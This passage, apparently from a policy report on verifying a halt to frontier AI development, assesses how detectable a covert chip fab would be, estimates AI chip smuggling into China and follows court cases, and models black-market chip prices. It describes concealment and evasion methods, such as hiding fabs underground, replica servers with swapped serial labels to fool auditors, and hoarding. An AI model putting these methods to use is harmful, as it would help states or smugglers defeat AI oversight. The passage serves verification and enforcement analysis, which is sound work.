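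Building a fab underground would hide it, but the excavation could still be detected. According to Branwen, Norwegian experience suggests that ordinary underground construction costs about 25% more than building on the surface. Protection against heavy bombs would cost far more. Duplicating Cheyenne Mountain, the American command bunker in Colorado, would cost about $18 billion, according to a 1997 estimate, and Branwen thinks a modern fab might need more room than that. Scher and Thiergart write that governments already have instruments that detect underground construction, but that these can't show on their own what the space is for.

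Once the fab was running, its electricity use might attract attention. Branwen puts one plant's use at 55–65 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts. A government could avoid the public grid by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. But nearly all the electricity a fab uses ends up as heat, which is harder to hide. Analysts can look for it in infrared images, or look for roofs where snow doesn't settle.

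Fabs also rinse their wafers constantly, so a large one needs a plentiful water supply, a purification plant and somewhere to discharge the waste. It can have more than 40 miles of pipes for ultrapure water. Uranium centrifuges release distinctive particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, but Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. The waste from a secret fab would probably look much like the waste from a legal one making older chips.

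The same problem affects purchases of materials. Fabs buy very pure wafers, light-sensitive films, neon mixtures for DUV lasers and fluorine compounds for etching and cleaning, often from a few specialist suppliers. A country with no chip industry would find these purchases hard to explain, but one with dozens of lawful fabs could order slightly more than they needed and send the extra to a hidden fab. Scher and Thiergart rate tracking materials and parts as only moderately feasible and estimate that it would take one to three years to prepare. They aren't sure that the raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking.

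Machines are easier to track. Harack and colleagues suggest following EUV machines and other specialised equipment to identify every relevant fab. But a government could secretly keep old machines it claimed to have destroyed, and so would not need to buy any.

Baker would have inspectors watch the destruction and leave cameras running when they aren't there. Baker also suggests storing chips until they are obsolete, but this would be little use for lithography machines because they can run for decades. The greatest risk would come at the start of a halt, when owners might be dismantling hundreds of machines at many sites. Inspectors would also have to make sure nobody had removed the most valuable parts beforehand.

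Trained people are also scarce. Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring the hundreds to thousands of experts who could contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip fabrication. They must mean only the very best, since TSMC alone employs 84,000 people. If a few hundred experienced lithography and process engineers changed jobs and stopped publishing or travelling, foreign intelligence services would probably notice. But China has enough engineers that it could staff a small fab without their absence being so obvious.

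Most of these signs would be fainter at a small fab. Branwen asks whether somebody could secretly build a *competitive* fab, one that could sell chips at the market price. A government that wanted chips for its own use wouldn't have to compete, and might be satisfied with 1,000 wafers a month, a twentieth of the capacity first planned for Arizona. The fab would still need at least one of every type of machine, so it couldn't be a twentieth of the size, but it could be far smaller than Fab 42.

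By a rough calculation, such a fab would need only two lithography machines. If each wafer goes through lithography 80 times and each machine handles 100 wafers an hour, less than half the rate of ASML's current EUV model, then 1,000 wafers a month take 800 hours of machine time. A month has about 730 hours, so one machine would not quite be enough. By ChinaTalk's count, China imported about 180 immersion machines in 2024 and 2025 together. If inspectors lost track of just over 1% of those, this fab could have the two it needs.

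### What a small hidden fab could make

Suppose that the fab processes 1,000 wafers a month, that each has room for 60 large chips, and that 30% of the chips work. All three numbers are assumptions. The yearly output is

1,000 × 12 × 60 × 0.30 = 216,000 chips.

The hidden fab's 216,000 chips would be about 1% of the world's stock of 20.2 million leading AI chips, but a larger share of a year's production. Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-centre processors in 2023, according to a study that Harack and colleagues cite. The fab's chips would be just under 6% of that, though world output has grown a great deal since then. If the industry made half of today's stock in the past year, the fab would add about 2% to annual output.

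It would be a large producer by the standards of a single country, though. The American official Jeffrey Kessler thought Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025.

How much such a fab matters depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. If each chip is as fast as Nvidia's A100, a year's output equals about 72,000 H100s, compared with an American total of 30 million or more. But the fab would need only about four hours to make enough chips, roughly a hundred, to reach the MIRI draft's training limit within a year.

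The yield is the most doubtful assumption. In the model *Y* = e^(−*AD*), where *A* is chip area and *D* is defect density, a 30% yield on 8 cm² chips requires about 0.15 defects per square centimetre, which would be very good for a new fab working in secret. Output falls quickly if the defect density is higher.

| Defects per cm² | Yield | Chips a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 45% | 324,000 |
| 0.15 | 30% | 216,000 |
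| 0.30 | 9% | 65,000 |
| 0.50 | 1.8% | 13,000 |

Engineers could respond by designing smaller chips and connecting more of them. With 0.5 defects per square centimetre, 37% of 2 cm² chips would still work. Total computing power would then depend much more on packaging and on the links between chips.

Memory would limit production even if the fab's yield was good. The H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, each containing eight DRAM chips, so 216,000 processors would need 1.08 million stacks, or 8.64 million DRAM chips. If a wafer gave 300 usable chips after losses in stacking, the government would need 28,800 memory wafers a year, or 2,400 a month. Its hidden memory plant would have to process more than twice as many wafers as its processor fab.

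It could try to divert finished memory stacks instead, but only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make them in large numbers, and inspectors would be watching all three. It could also use ordinary memory and accept much slower chips.

A government would have to hide packaging as well as the processor fab. Koopmanschap and Barten write that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging used in leading AI chips and that nobody else can match its scale and yield. The government could make the interposers with older equipment. If each wafer held 30, it would need another 600 wafers a month. It would also need people who could join large processors to stacked memory without ruining either.

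### How long nuclear plants stayed secret

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how long a covert fab would go undetected. Hidden nuclear plants are the closest comparison. The starting dates below are approximate, and some are disputed.

| Project | Work began | Exposed | Time hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's secret uranium enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | 9 years | Defeat in the Gulf War, a defector and special inspections |
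| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | 2000 | 2002 | 2 years | An exile group, and probably Western intelligence before it |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | 2006 | 2009 | 3 years | Western intelligence |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | 2001 | 2007 | 6 years | Foreign intelligence and an Israeli air strike |

Iraq is the most worrying case because inspectors were visiting the country throughout its secret nuclear programme. They checked declared nuclear material at the Tuwaitha research centre while Iraqi scientists worked on the programme in other buildings there. Intelligence agencies didn't know how large the programme was. Inspectors uncovered it only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave them much greater powers.

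Iran's enrichment sites stayed secret for less time, though its centrifuge research dated back to the 1980s. An exile group publicly revealed Natanz in August 2002, but according to Baker, some analysts argue that American intelligence had already told the IAEA about it. Fordow's location inside a mountain protected it better from bombs than from discovery. Iran itself declared the site in September 2009, a few days before Western leaders announced it, reportedly because it had learned that their intelligence services knew about it.

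The IAEA has investigated undeclared nuclear facilities in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Baker found that in Iran, Syria and North Korea, the agency acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence services. In Iraq, it had special powers granted after the Gulf War. Ordinary inspections weren't the main reason for any of these investigations.

Part of the explanation is that the original safeguards agreements focused on declared sites and let the agency inspect others only in extreme cases. After the failure in Iraq, governments drew up the Additional Protocol, which makes it much easier for inspectors to visit suspicious places. Baker knows of no major failure under this stronger system. But the record would not include undiscovered failures, and few of the countries that cheated had the protocol in force at the time.

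Harack and colleagues point out that a government may prefer to keep quiet about what its intelligence services learn, because revealing it may also reveal how they learned it. An accusation can also take years. According to Baker, the United States publicly accused Russia of developing a missile banned by the INF Treaty about five years after the work began. The delay didn't matter very much, because Russia deployed the missile slowly and in small numbers, but it could matter much more with a secret fab.

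The four nuclear projects in the table stayed hidden for about 20 years altogether, which is one exposure for every five years of hiding. TSMC's first Arizona fab took roughly three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production. If a covert fab took as long and had the same constant risk of exposure, its chance of starting production before anyone found it would be

e^(−3.5/5) ≈ 50%.

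Substantially upgrading an existing fab takes about two years, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. If a government could convert an older plant in that time, the chance would rise to 67%. A fab that reached production would run for another five years on average, enough to make about a million chips at the output assumed above.

These results are very rough because they come from only four cases. The calculation leaves out any plants that nobody has found, so it may overstate the risk of exposure. It also treats Fordow as secret until 2009, although Western intelligence had found it earlier. Most importantly, a fab depends far more on foreign machines and specialised suppliers than a centrifuge plant does, so it would probably be easier to find. But even if the risk of exposure were twice as high, the chance of reaching production in three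 and a half years would be about 25%.

### How confident the researchers are

Baker tentatively considers the proposed system for tracking AI chips highly reliable. It has at least five layers of defence against anyone secretly holding many AI chips, and Baker thinks some of these layers could each detect a violation at least 90% of the time. That estimate is a judgement based on the success of similar methods in nuclear arms control, but nobody has yet tried them in a fab.

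Even mediocre layers could be enough if they were independent. Five layers that each had a 30% chance of catching a violation would together have an 83% chance, just enough to deter the government in the earlier example that expected AI to bring it dominance. But the layers may fail together, because a government that controls the fab, the power company and the customs service could falsify all their records consistently.

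Scher and Thiergart write that secretly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult". They think international rules and whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect an attempt. They also rate physically inspecting fabs as highly feasible within a year. Barnett and colleagues later gave inspecting working fabs only a medium rating. These ratings are the researchers' own estimates.

Harack and colleagues at Oxford are much more doubtful about whistleblowers. They argue that when the stakes are high, a government can hire only loyal people and keep inspectors away from anyone who has seen a violation. On this view, the fewer people a secret fab needs, the less likely a whistleblower is to come forward. The history of nuclear programmes gives both groups some support, since a defector helped to expose Iraq's programme, but only after Iraq had lost a war.

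Harack and colleagues also conclude that satellites and spies alone can't verify limits on AI development, because they reveal little about what a computer is doing. This limitation matters less for a hidden fab, because its existence would be a violation whatever it was making. The Oxford report deliberately doesn't examine the chip supply chain in depth, so its optimistic conclusion about verifying AI development in data centres within a few years isn't a finding about fabs.

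Koopmanschap and Barten make the boldest claim, that covert fabs can't produce frontier AI chips today because the necessary size and complexity make them infeasible to build. They expect this to remain true in the coming years. Their evidence is how concentrated the industry is, not a test of whether a fab can be detected, and their measurements of what satellites can find are for data centres.

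They expect covert fabs to become feasible as better software makes it possible to break an agreement with fewer, simpler chips. Even then, they argue, the fab would be larger and easier to find than the data centre that used its chips, so inspectors would lose the ability to find hidden data centres before hidden fabs.

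## What chip smuggling shows today

There is no known case of a secret fab for advanced chips, so estimates of how long one could stay hidden have to rely on nuclear history. There is far more evidence of diversion, the movement of lawfully made chips to buyers who aren't allowed to have them. American rules have barred Nvidia's best chips from China since October 2022, but Chinese buyers have still obtained large numbers of them.

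Large-scale smuggling seems to have begun about a year after the rules took effect. In written testimony to the House science committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen reported no public evidence of it before October 2023. Until that month, Chinese companies could still legally buy Nvidia's slightly weakened A800. By mid-2024, journalists at the technology news site The Information had interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million.

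### How many chips

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Most later estimates build on this paper.

They used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain number and calculates the total, giving a spread of possible totals. They modelled shell companies in third countries that buy small lots from resellers and send them on, and real cloud companies that act as fronts, buying in bulk and passing some of the chips to China. Most of the inputs came from press reports. As a rough check, the researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips, which implied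 a stock of around 100,000 H100s. They call these data patchy and probably unreliable.

The median estimate is that smuggled chips supplied about 10% of the computing power that China acquired in 2024 for training, with a range of 1% to 40%.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents (90% range) had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. Epoch AI based the estimate on counts of both diverted and resold chips.

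At the export end, researchers added up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing. The total was about 157,000, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. They then lowered it to account for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have reached China, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The estimate depends most on the detection rate, for which Epoch AI's median guess is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80% (a footnote gives 60% as the upper end).

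The median result for the export end, about 530,000, implies that roughly 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents arrived. The total smuggled would be about 160,000 if those were 80% of it, and 1.3 million if they were 10%. Epoch AI chose its detection rate, the most important number in the calculation, partly by looking at tax evasion and corporate fraud rather than smuggling.

Epoch AI estimated the Chinese end of the trade by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Seventy-five sellers with 1,600 chips each, near the middle of both ranges on a logarithmic scale, would handle 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the total to about 146,000. A few very large sellers could push the total much higher. Over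 the two years, this method gives a median estimate of about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

The two methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Some of the same chips appear in both counts, and the figures for sellers come largely from CNAS. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 also starts from the CNAS number. The export count is also weak because two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up almost 90% of it, and neither has gone to trial.

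Customs records provide a better check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the $3.2 billion gap were all AI servers like those in the Super Micro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents from one country. But trade statistics often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, such as goods that only pass through a port.

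Even the low estimate of 290,000 is about 9,000 times the number of H100s needed to reach the MIRI draft's training limit in a year. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 alone is 480,000, while the small hidden fab imagined in the previous section would make 72,000 a year.

The median for 2024 was 159,000, so smuggled computing power tripled in a year. The number of chips rose by only about two-thirds. The rest of the increase came from Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, including the B200 and B300, which each do more computation.

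### The cases in court

The clearest convictions come from Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation based in Texas. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. The usually quoted figure of $160 million is the value of the H100s and H200s that Hsu and others exported or tried to export between October 2024 and May 2025. Agents seized more than $50 million worth of chips in the wider operation. Epoch AI, working from the plea agreement, counts 1,776 chips that probably reached China. At $30,000 each, they would be worth about $53 million, a third of the $160 million. Prosecutors have charged two other men in connection with the network.

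The Super Micro case is much bigger. Press reports put it at anything from $510 million to $2.5 billion, but these figures cover different things. In the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia, acting on the defendants' instructions, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. Servers worth $510 million allegedly went on to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

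The smaller sum is therefore the minimum diverted in about three weeks, and the larger is the most this buyer could have diverted over two years. Because the indictment alleges that most of the servers reached China, Epoch AI assumes that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth did.

The Justice Department doesn't name the manufacturer, but Super Micro confirmed its links to the accused in a statement quoted in AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged the company, which says the men broke its rules.

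One of the three, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third man is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Patel (2026) reports in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that the court has moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027. Sun's plea makes it much more likely that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish how many servers reached China or what Liaw knew.

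Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, announced indictments on 24 August 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). They accuse eight people of falsely declaring that 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips would stay in Taiwan. Seventy-four servers left for China through several places, including Japan and Indonesia, and customs officers stopped the other 56, according to Stan's *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (2026). Stan also counts a ninth defendant, who faces separate charges of taking money from a distributor. GZERO Media values the 74 servers at roughly $40 million, or about $540,000 each.

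The Taiwanese charges, forgery and breach of trust, carry a maximum sentence of five years, while Sun's export-control count alone carries up to 20. At a November hearing, a manager at the company that provided space for the servers denied any crime and compared the company's role to a landlord's, according to the Taiwanese news report *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿* (UDN).

The other American cases vary greatly in size. Federal agents arrested a man in October 2026 on charges of smuggling servers with $300 million worth of AI chips, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. In a much smaller case, prosecutors allege that a group used a Florida property company to send 400 A100s to China before officials blocked its later shipments, according to The Western Journal's *DOJ Announces Charges Against 3 Chinese Men*.

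Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, hasn't faced charges, but it greatly affects the estimates. The non-profit research group C4ADS (2026) examined it in a study of how restricted chips probably reach China. According to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips, worth $4.6 billion in total. Nvidia found about 86,000 of them at the company's sites, which leaves 50,000 unaccounted for. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* seems to be wrong in presenting the full $4.6 billion as the value of the hardware that went to China through Megaspeed.

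Some of those 50,000 may be in storage or in lawful use elsewhere. The Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, according to The Straits Times' *US probes if Alice Huang helped smuggle Super Micro products*. The US government has also put the company on a trade blacklist, according to GZERO Media.

### Why the checks fail

In nearly all the large cases, a company that looks legitimate orders servers in a country where it may lawfully buy them, falsely states that it will use them there, and sends them on. The buyer may be a shell company or a real cloud business. Chinese universities also get smaller quantities through contracts for other equipment. C4ADS found at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026. These seem to be a very small part of the trade, though many contracts may not mention the chips.

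The export rules rely heavily on what the buyer says, and the people who check it often have a financial reason to accept it. Nvidia requires buyers of its most powerful servers to certify where the servers will be used and to allow visits. According to GZERO Media, Nvidia and Super Micro often leave these checks to local salespeople, who earn more when they sell more.

In the Taiwanese case, for example, government officials with nothing to gain from the sale did better than the companies' own checks. Nvidia and Super Micro sent staff to inspect the buyer's site in September 2025. Prosecutors say a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch knew the rented space couldn't run 130 such servers and that the supposed lease was only a price quotation, but hid this from Nvidia's reviewers. When the final 56 servers reached customs, officials asked for an export permit. The application contained false information,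 and this time the fraud failed, according to UDN.

Government inspections can fail too. In the Super Micro case, the Justice Department alleges that the defendants filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas to deceive the manufacturer's auditors, and later used some of the replicas on the Commerce Department. The defendants had allegedly moved serial-number labels onto the replicas.

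The MIRI draft's chip registers would face the same problem, since a matching label proves little. An inspector could learn more by switching the machines on or reading the electricity meter. According to Engadget, officials told Bloomberg that the buyer would have needed about 100 megawatts of data-centre space, and Thailand, where it was based, had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation. Nvidia disputes that this should have been a warning, arguing that a start-up may buy servers first and use them to help finance the data centre.

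The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is in charge of the rules, has few resources. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made about $140 million from just three reported deals, while the bureau had about $55 million a year to enforce all export controls. CNAS recommends a larger budget, rewards for whistleblowers, and a duty to notify the bureau whenever a controlled chip is exported or changes owner. It also recommends software that lets a chip's owner prove that the chip isn't in China. The MIRI draft already includes a stricter version of the notification rule, so a new agreement need not have this gap.

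Perhaps the biggest weakness is that American law can't be enforced inside China, where selling the chips is legal and traders advertise them on social media. A halt that included China would oblige Beijing to stop this trade, and Beijing can search warehouses and bank accounts there, which BIS cannot. Because the Chinese government mostly tolerates the trade today, the smuggling record may exaggerate how much would leak if that government turned against it. The record is a weaker guide to what would happen if China signed an agreement and cheated.

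The Chinese market also supplies other countries. One seller in Shenzhen told The Washington Post that his customers include Russians and Iranians, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

### What buyers pay

In November 2026, several news outlets reported that a server with eight B300 chips cost up to $3 million in China but about $550,000 in the United States. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* attributes the comparison to the New York Post, which found traders advertising the servers in online videos. People in the trade warned that many of the sellers might be middlemen or scammers.

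Better reporting supports the Chinese price. The Washington Post's correspondent received quotes of $3 million to $3.4 million at an electronics market in Shenzhen. Three resellers told the South China Morning Post that the price had held at around 22 million yuan, or $3 million, for several weeks, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), a repost of a commentary on the newspaper's findings. These are still asking prices, and two of the resellers said buyers had to wait several weeks or longer.

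The American price is less reliable. The $550,000 figure matches one that Reuters obtained in April, published in The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. By late November, American listings ranged from $770,000 to $1.2 million, according to Freedom Bunker. A Chinese buyer therefore probably paid 2.5 to 4 times the American price, rather than more than five times.

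The first row below covers the older B200 and uses Financial Times figures cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. The June price also comes from the Financial Times, cited by Thubron in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. The other rows use the Reuters and South China Morning Post figures.

| Date | Eight-chip server | Price in China | Price in the US | China price ÷ US price |
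|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | B200 | 3–3.5 million yuan ($420,000–490,000) | – | about 1.5 |
| Late 2025 | B300 | 4 million yuan ($589,000) | $500,000 | 1.2 |
| April 2026 | B300 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $550,000 | 1.8 |
| June 2026 | B300 | over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $400,000–550,000 | 2–2.8 |
| November 2026 | B300 | 22 million yuan ($3 million) | $770,000–1.2 million | 2.5–4 |

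Changes in the rules explain part of this. In April 2025, Washington stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Demand for smuggled B200s soared, and buyers received at least $1 billion worth of banned chips in about three months. Black-market trade slowed when Washington announced that H20 sales could resume.

The next jump nearly doubled B300 prices by April 2026. Reuters' sources linked it to the crackdown on smuggling, especially the charges against Liaw in March, and also mentioned strong demand. Three Chinese AI developers had reported that use of their models grew as much as six- or sevenfold between December and February or March.

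The Commerce Department's licensing rule for foreign data centres took effect in November, making it harder for Chinese AI companies to rent advanced chips abroad. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the department also said shipments of advanced chips to five countries would need licences, with an exception for companies based in the United States. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

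The new rules can't explain most of the year's price increase, because the Chinese price had already reached about 15 million yuan a few months earlier. But they seem to have divided the market. B300 rents in China rose by nearly 10% in the second half of November, while the American rent fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19. Used B300 systems also went on sale outside China, as data-centre operators in Southeast Asia tried to reduce their exposure. At the American rent, $3 million would rent eight chips continuously for about six years, according to Freedom Bunker. Few people would buy a smuggled server at that price if they could lawfully rent one.

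Beijing has made the shortage worse. It discouraged purchases of the H20 after Washington allowed them again, and in May 2026 it banned imports of several Nvidia models, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. In November it stopped delivery of 600,000 H200s, which piled up in Hong Kong warehouses. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but calculates at the same speed, so this decision kept out almost as much computing power as Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in during 2024 and 2025 combined. Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips instead, although it has made exceptions for a few of the largest firms.

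The premium is the best sign that American enforcement has some effect. In September 2024, the Financial Times found that Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which suggests the controls were not working well then. But prices don't measure how many chips get through. A higher premium also means more profit for the smugglers who remain in business. In mid-2025, a seller could make a little over $100,000 on a B200 server. By November 2026, the gap between the American and Chinese prices of a B300 server was about $2 million.

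### Smuggled chips come from lawful factories

Everyone in these cases obtained chips that Nvidia had designed and its lawful suppliers had made. Stan notes that even the Taiwanese case, close to the factories, involves no diverted manufacturing. TSMC's unwitting production for Huawei comes closest to an exception, but that factory was also legal.

A halt would cut off the supply of new chips that smugglers draw on today. The industry makes millions of AI chips a year, so even a small smuggled share can matter. Smugglers would then have to get chips from data centres, warehouses or undeclared stocks, and theft might become more important. It is already growing in California, where cargo thefts rose 29% to $356 million in 2026, mostly because of stolen Nvidia hardware, according to 24 Chasa. Some thieves pose as lorry drivers and collect the servers from warehouses.

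No illegal fabs appear in the court records, but that is weak evidence that nobody could build one, because buyers have had little reason to try. A leading-edge fab costs $20 billion, which would buy more than 50,000 B300 chips even at $3 million a server, if smugglers could find that many. The buyer could start using them within weeks or months, without training engineers or learning to make a working chip.

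## How a black market would respond if open production ended

A complete halt would end the supply of new lawful chips within months. Anyone who then wanted an illegal chip would have to get an old one from its owner, steal one, buy from someone who had stocked up beforehand, or find a manufacturer willing to defy the ban. The first three sources all draw on the same limited stock, which only secret manufacturing could increase.

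### Old chips

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes tracking new chip production as considerably easier than tracking chips that companies have already sold. If that is right, chips sold before production ended would be the black market's main source.

A halt would make advanced chips more valuable even if demand did not rise. A chip is worth what it can earn, and its earnings normally fall as newer chips do the same work more cheaply. If a chip earns $20,000 in its first year and its earnings then fall by 30% a year, it earns about $55,000 over five years, ignoring interest and running costs. If no newer chips appear and its earnings stay at $20,000 a year, it earns $100,000. Any shortage would raise its earnings further.

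Something similar happened in 2026, when demand for AI chips grew faster than supply. Between January and October, rents rose by 160% for Nvidia's H200 and 120% for the B200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, which cites the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The rent for the older H100 rose by 35%, and even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January. All the models the firm tracked rented for 9% to 143% more than they would have if their value had fallen steadily to nothing over six years.

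It is harder to say how high the rents are. Renting an H100 cost $3.28 an hour in early September, up 22% in a month, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). In mid-October, one index of actual transactions was $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026). Even at $2.74, an H100 rented around the clock brings in about $24,000 a year.

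Lawful owners would have a good reason to keep their chips, because under an agreement like MIRI's they could go on renting them out from declared data centres. A black-market buyer would have to offer more than those earnings, plus something for the risk. A halt would raise both the lawful earnings and the black-market price. If the black-market price rose more, owners would be more tempted to sell, and more chips would leak out for a while. But nobody would replace those chips, so the black market would have less to sell as they failed or inspectors seized them.

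### Theft and hoarding

Thieves now take many chips from lorries and warehouses, and a halt would end most deliveries of new ones. The best time to steal might be at the start, because MIRI's draft gives countries 120 days to move their larger clusters into declared facilities, which would put a lot of valuable hardware on the road. After that, thieves would have to break into guarded buildings or bribe the staff.

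A stolen chip would also be harder to sell. If inspectors kept a register of serial numbers, declared data centres could not easily use the chip, so the thief would need a buyer who was already hiding from the inspectors. Higher prices would encourage more attempts, but the number of successful thefts would depend mostly on how well owners guarded their chips and how often they moved them.

Hoarding would begin before the ban. AI chips are normally a poor thing to hoard because they lose value so quickly, but a halt would stop newer models from replacing them. Suppose a chip costs $40,000 today and a speculator expects to pay 10% a year for storage and interest. After two years the chip has cost $48,400. If there is no halt and it loses 30% of its value each year, it is worth $19,600. If there is a halt and the price triples, it is worth $120,000. With *q* as the probability of a halt, hoarding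 pays on average when

120,000*q* + 19,600(1 − *q*) > 48,400,

or when *q* is above about 29%. These prices are invented, but they show that speculators could start buying while they still thought a halt unlikely.

The memory panic of 1993 shows how quickly chip prices can rise. After the explosion at the Japanese resin plant, described earlier, speculators rushed to buy up DRAM. The average spot price rose from $39 to $89 a megabyte in four weeks, according to a newspaper report quoted in *Slowing Moore's Law*. Large companies such as IBM and Apple, which had long-term contracts, expected to pay about $30 more for the memory in each computer. Small manufacturers, which had to buy on the spot market, faced an extra $100 to $150.

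The industry quickly replaced the resin, but the memory shortage lasted until the end of 1995. One analyst said the shortage had been developing before the explosion and lasted so long for other reasons. The panic still made a mild shortage severe.

Memory has become scarce again because of AI. The average spot price of a common DRAM chip rose from $6.84 on 20 September 2025 to $27.20 on 1 December, according to Tom's Hardware. "Everyone is begging for supply," one person told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). This happened without a ban, so the rush to buy after a serious announcement of a halt could be much worse.

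Hoarders wouldn't sell everything at once. If they expected the price to rise faster than their costs, they would wait, so the price should climb gradually as the hoards ran down. A government with a hoard might never sell, since it would want the chips for itself.

Lawful buyers would also rush to buy, which could matter more than speculation. In some forecasts, the world's stock of AI computing power grows tenfold in two years. If governments announced a halt two years in advance, they could have to control ten times as much computing power as after an immediate one.

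### What a secretly made chip would cost

Only illicit manufacture could keep supplying new chips, and it would cap chip prices. If someone could secretly make a chip for $50,000, buyers wouldn't pay $200,000 for an equally good old one for long. But building a secret fab would take years, and prices would have no such cap until then.

The cost per chip depends mostly on how many chips the fab's cost is spread over. The table assumes that owners write off their investment in equal amounts over five years and that each wafer has room for 60 large chips. A large lawful fab processes 600,000 wafers a year, and 60% of its chips work. The covert fab, like the hidden plant described earlier, processes 12,000 wafers a year and makes 216,000 working chips, a yield of 30%.

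| Case | Investment | Good chips a year | Capital cost per good chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large lawful fab | $20 billion | 21.6 million | $185 |
| Covert fab | $20 billion | 216,000 | $18,500 |
| Covert fab with a rebuilt supply chain | $200 billion | 216,000 | $185,000 |

The covert fab makes one-hundredth as many good chips because it processes one-fiftieth as many wafers and its yield is half as high. A smaller fab would cost less than $20 billion. At $5 billion, the capital cost would be about $4,600 per chip instead of $18,500. But the table leaves out interest, which at 10% a year would raise the $18,500 to about $24,400.

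The last row applies if the suppliers have closed and a government has to recreate them. Its $200 billion figure is an assumption. For comparison, BCG and SIA (2021), a consultancy and the American chip industry's trade association, estimated that giving each region its own self-sufficient supply chain would have required $0.9 trillion to $1.2 trillion in additional investment. A covert supply chain could be much smaller, since it would only have to make a few kinds of chip, but the government would have to build it without help from companies that know how to do so.

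For comparison, Nvidia's B200, a lawful chip, costs about $6,400 to make, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce*. About $2,900 of this pays for high-bandwidth memory and $1,100 for packaging, while the processor itself makes up less than 15%. Nvidia's chief executive has given a price of $30,000 to $40,000 for chips of this generation, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI puts the profit margin at around 80%, but warns that Nvidia probably earns less because it mostly sells the chips inside larger systems.

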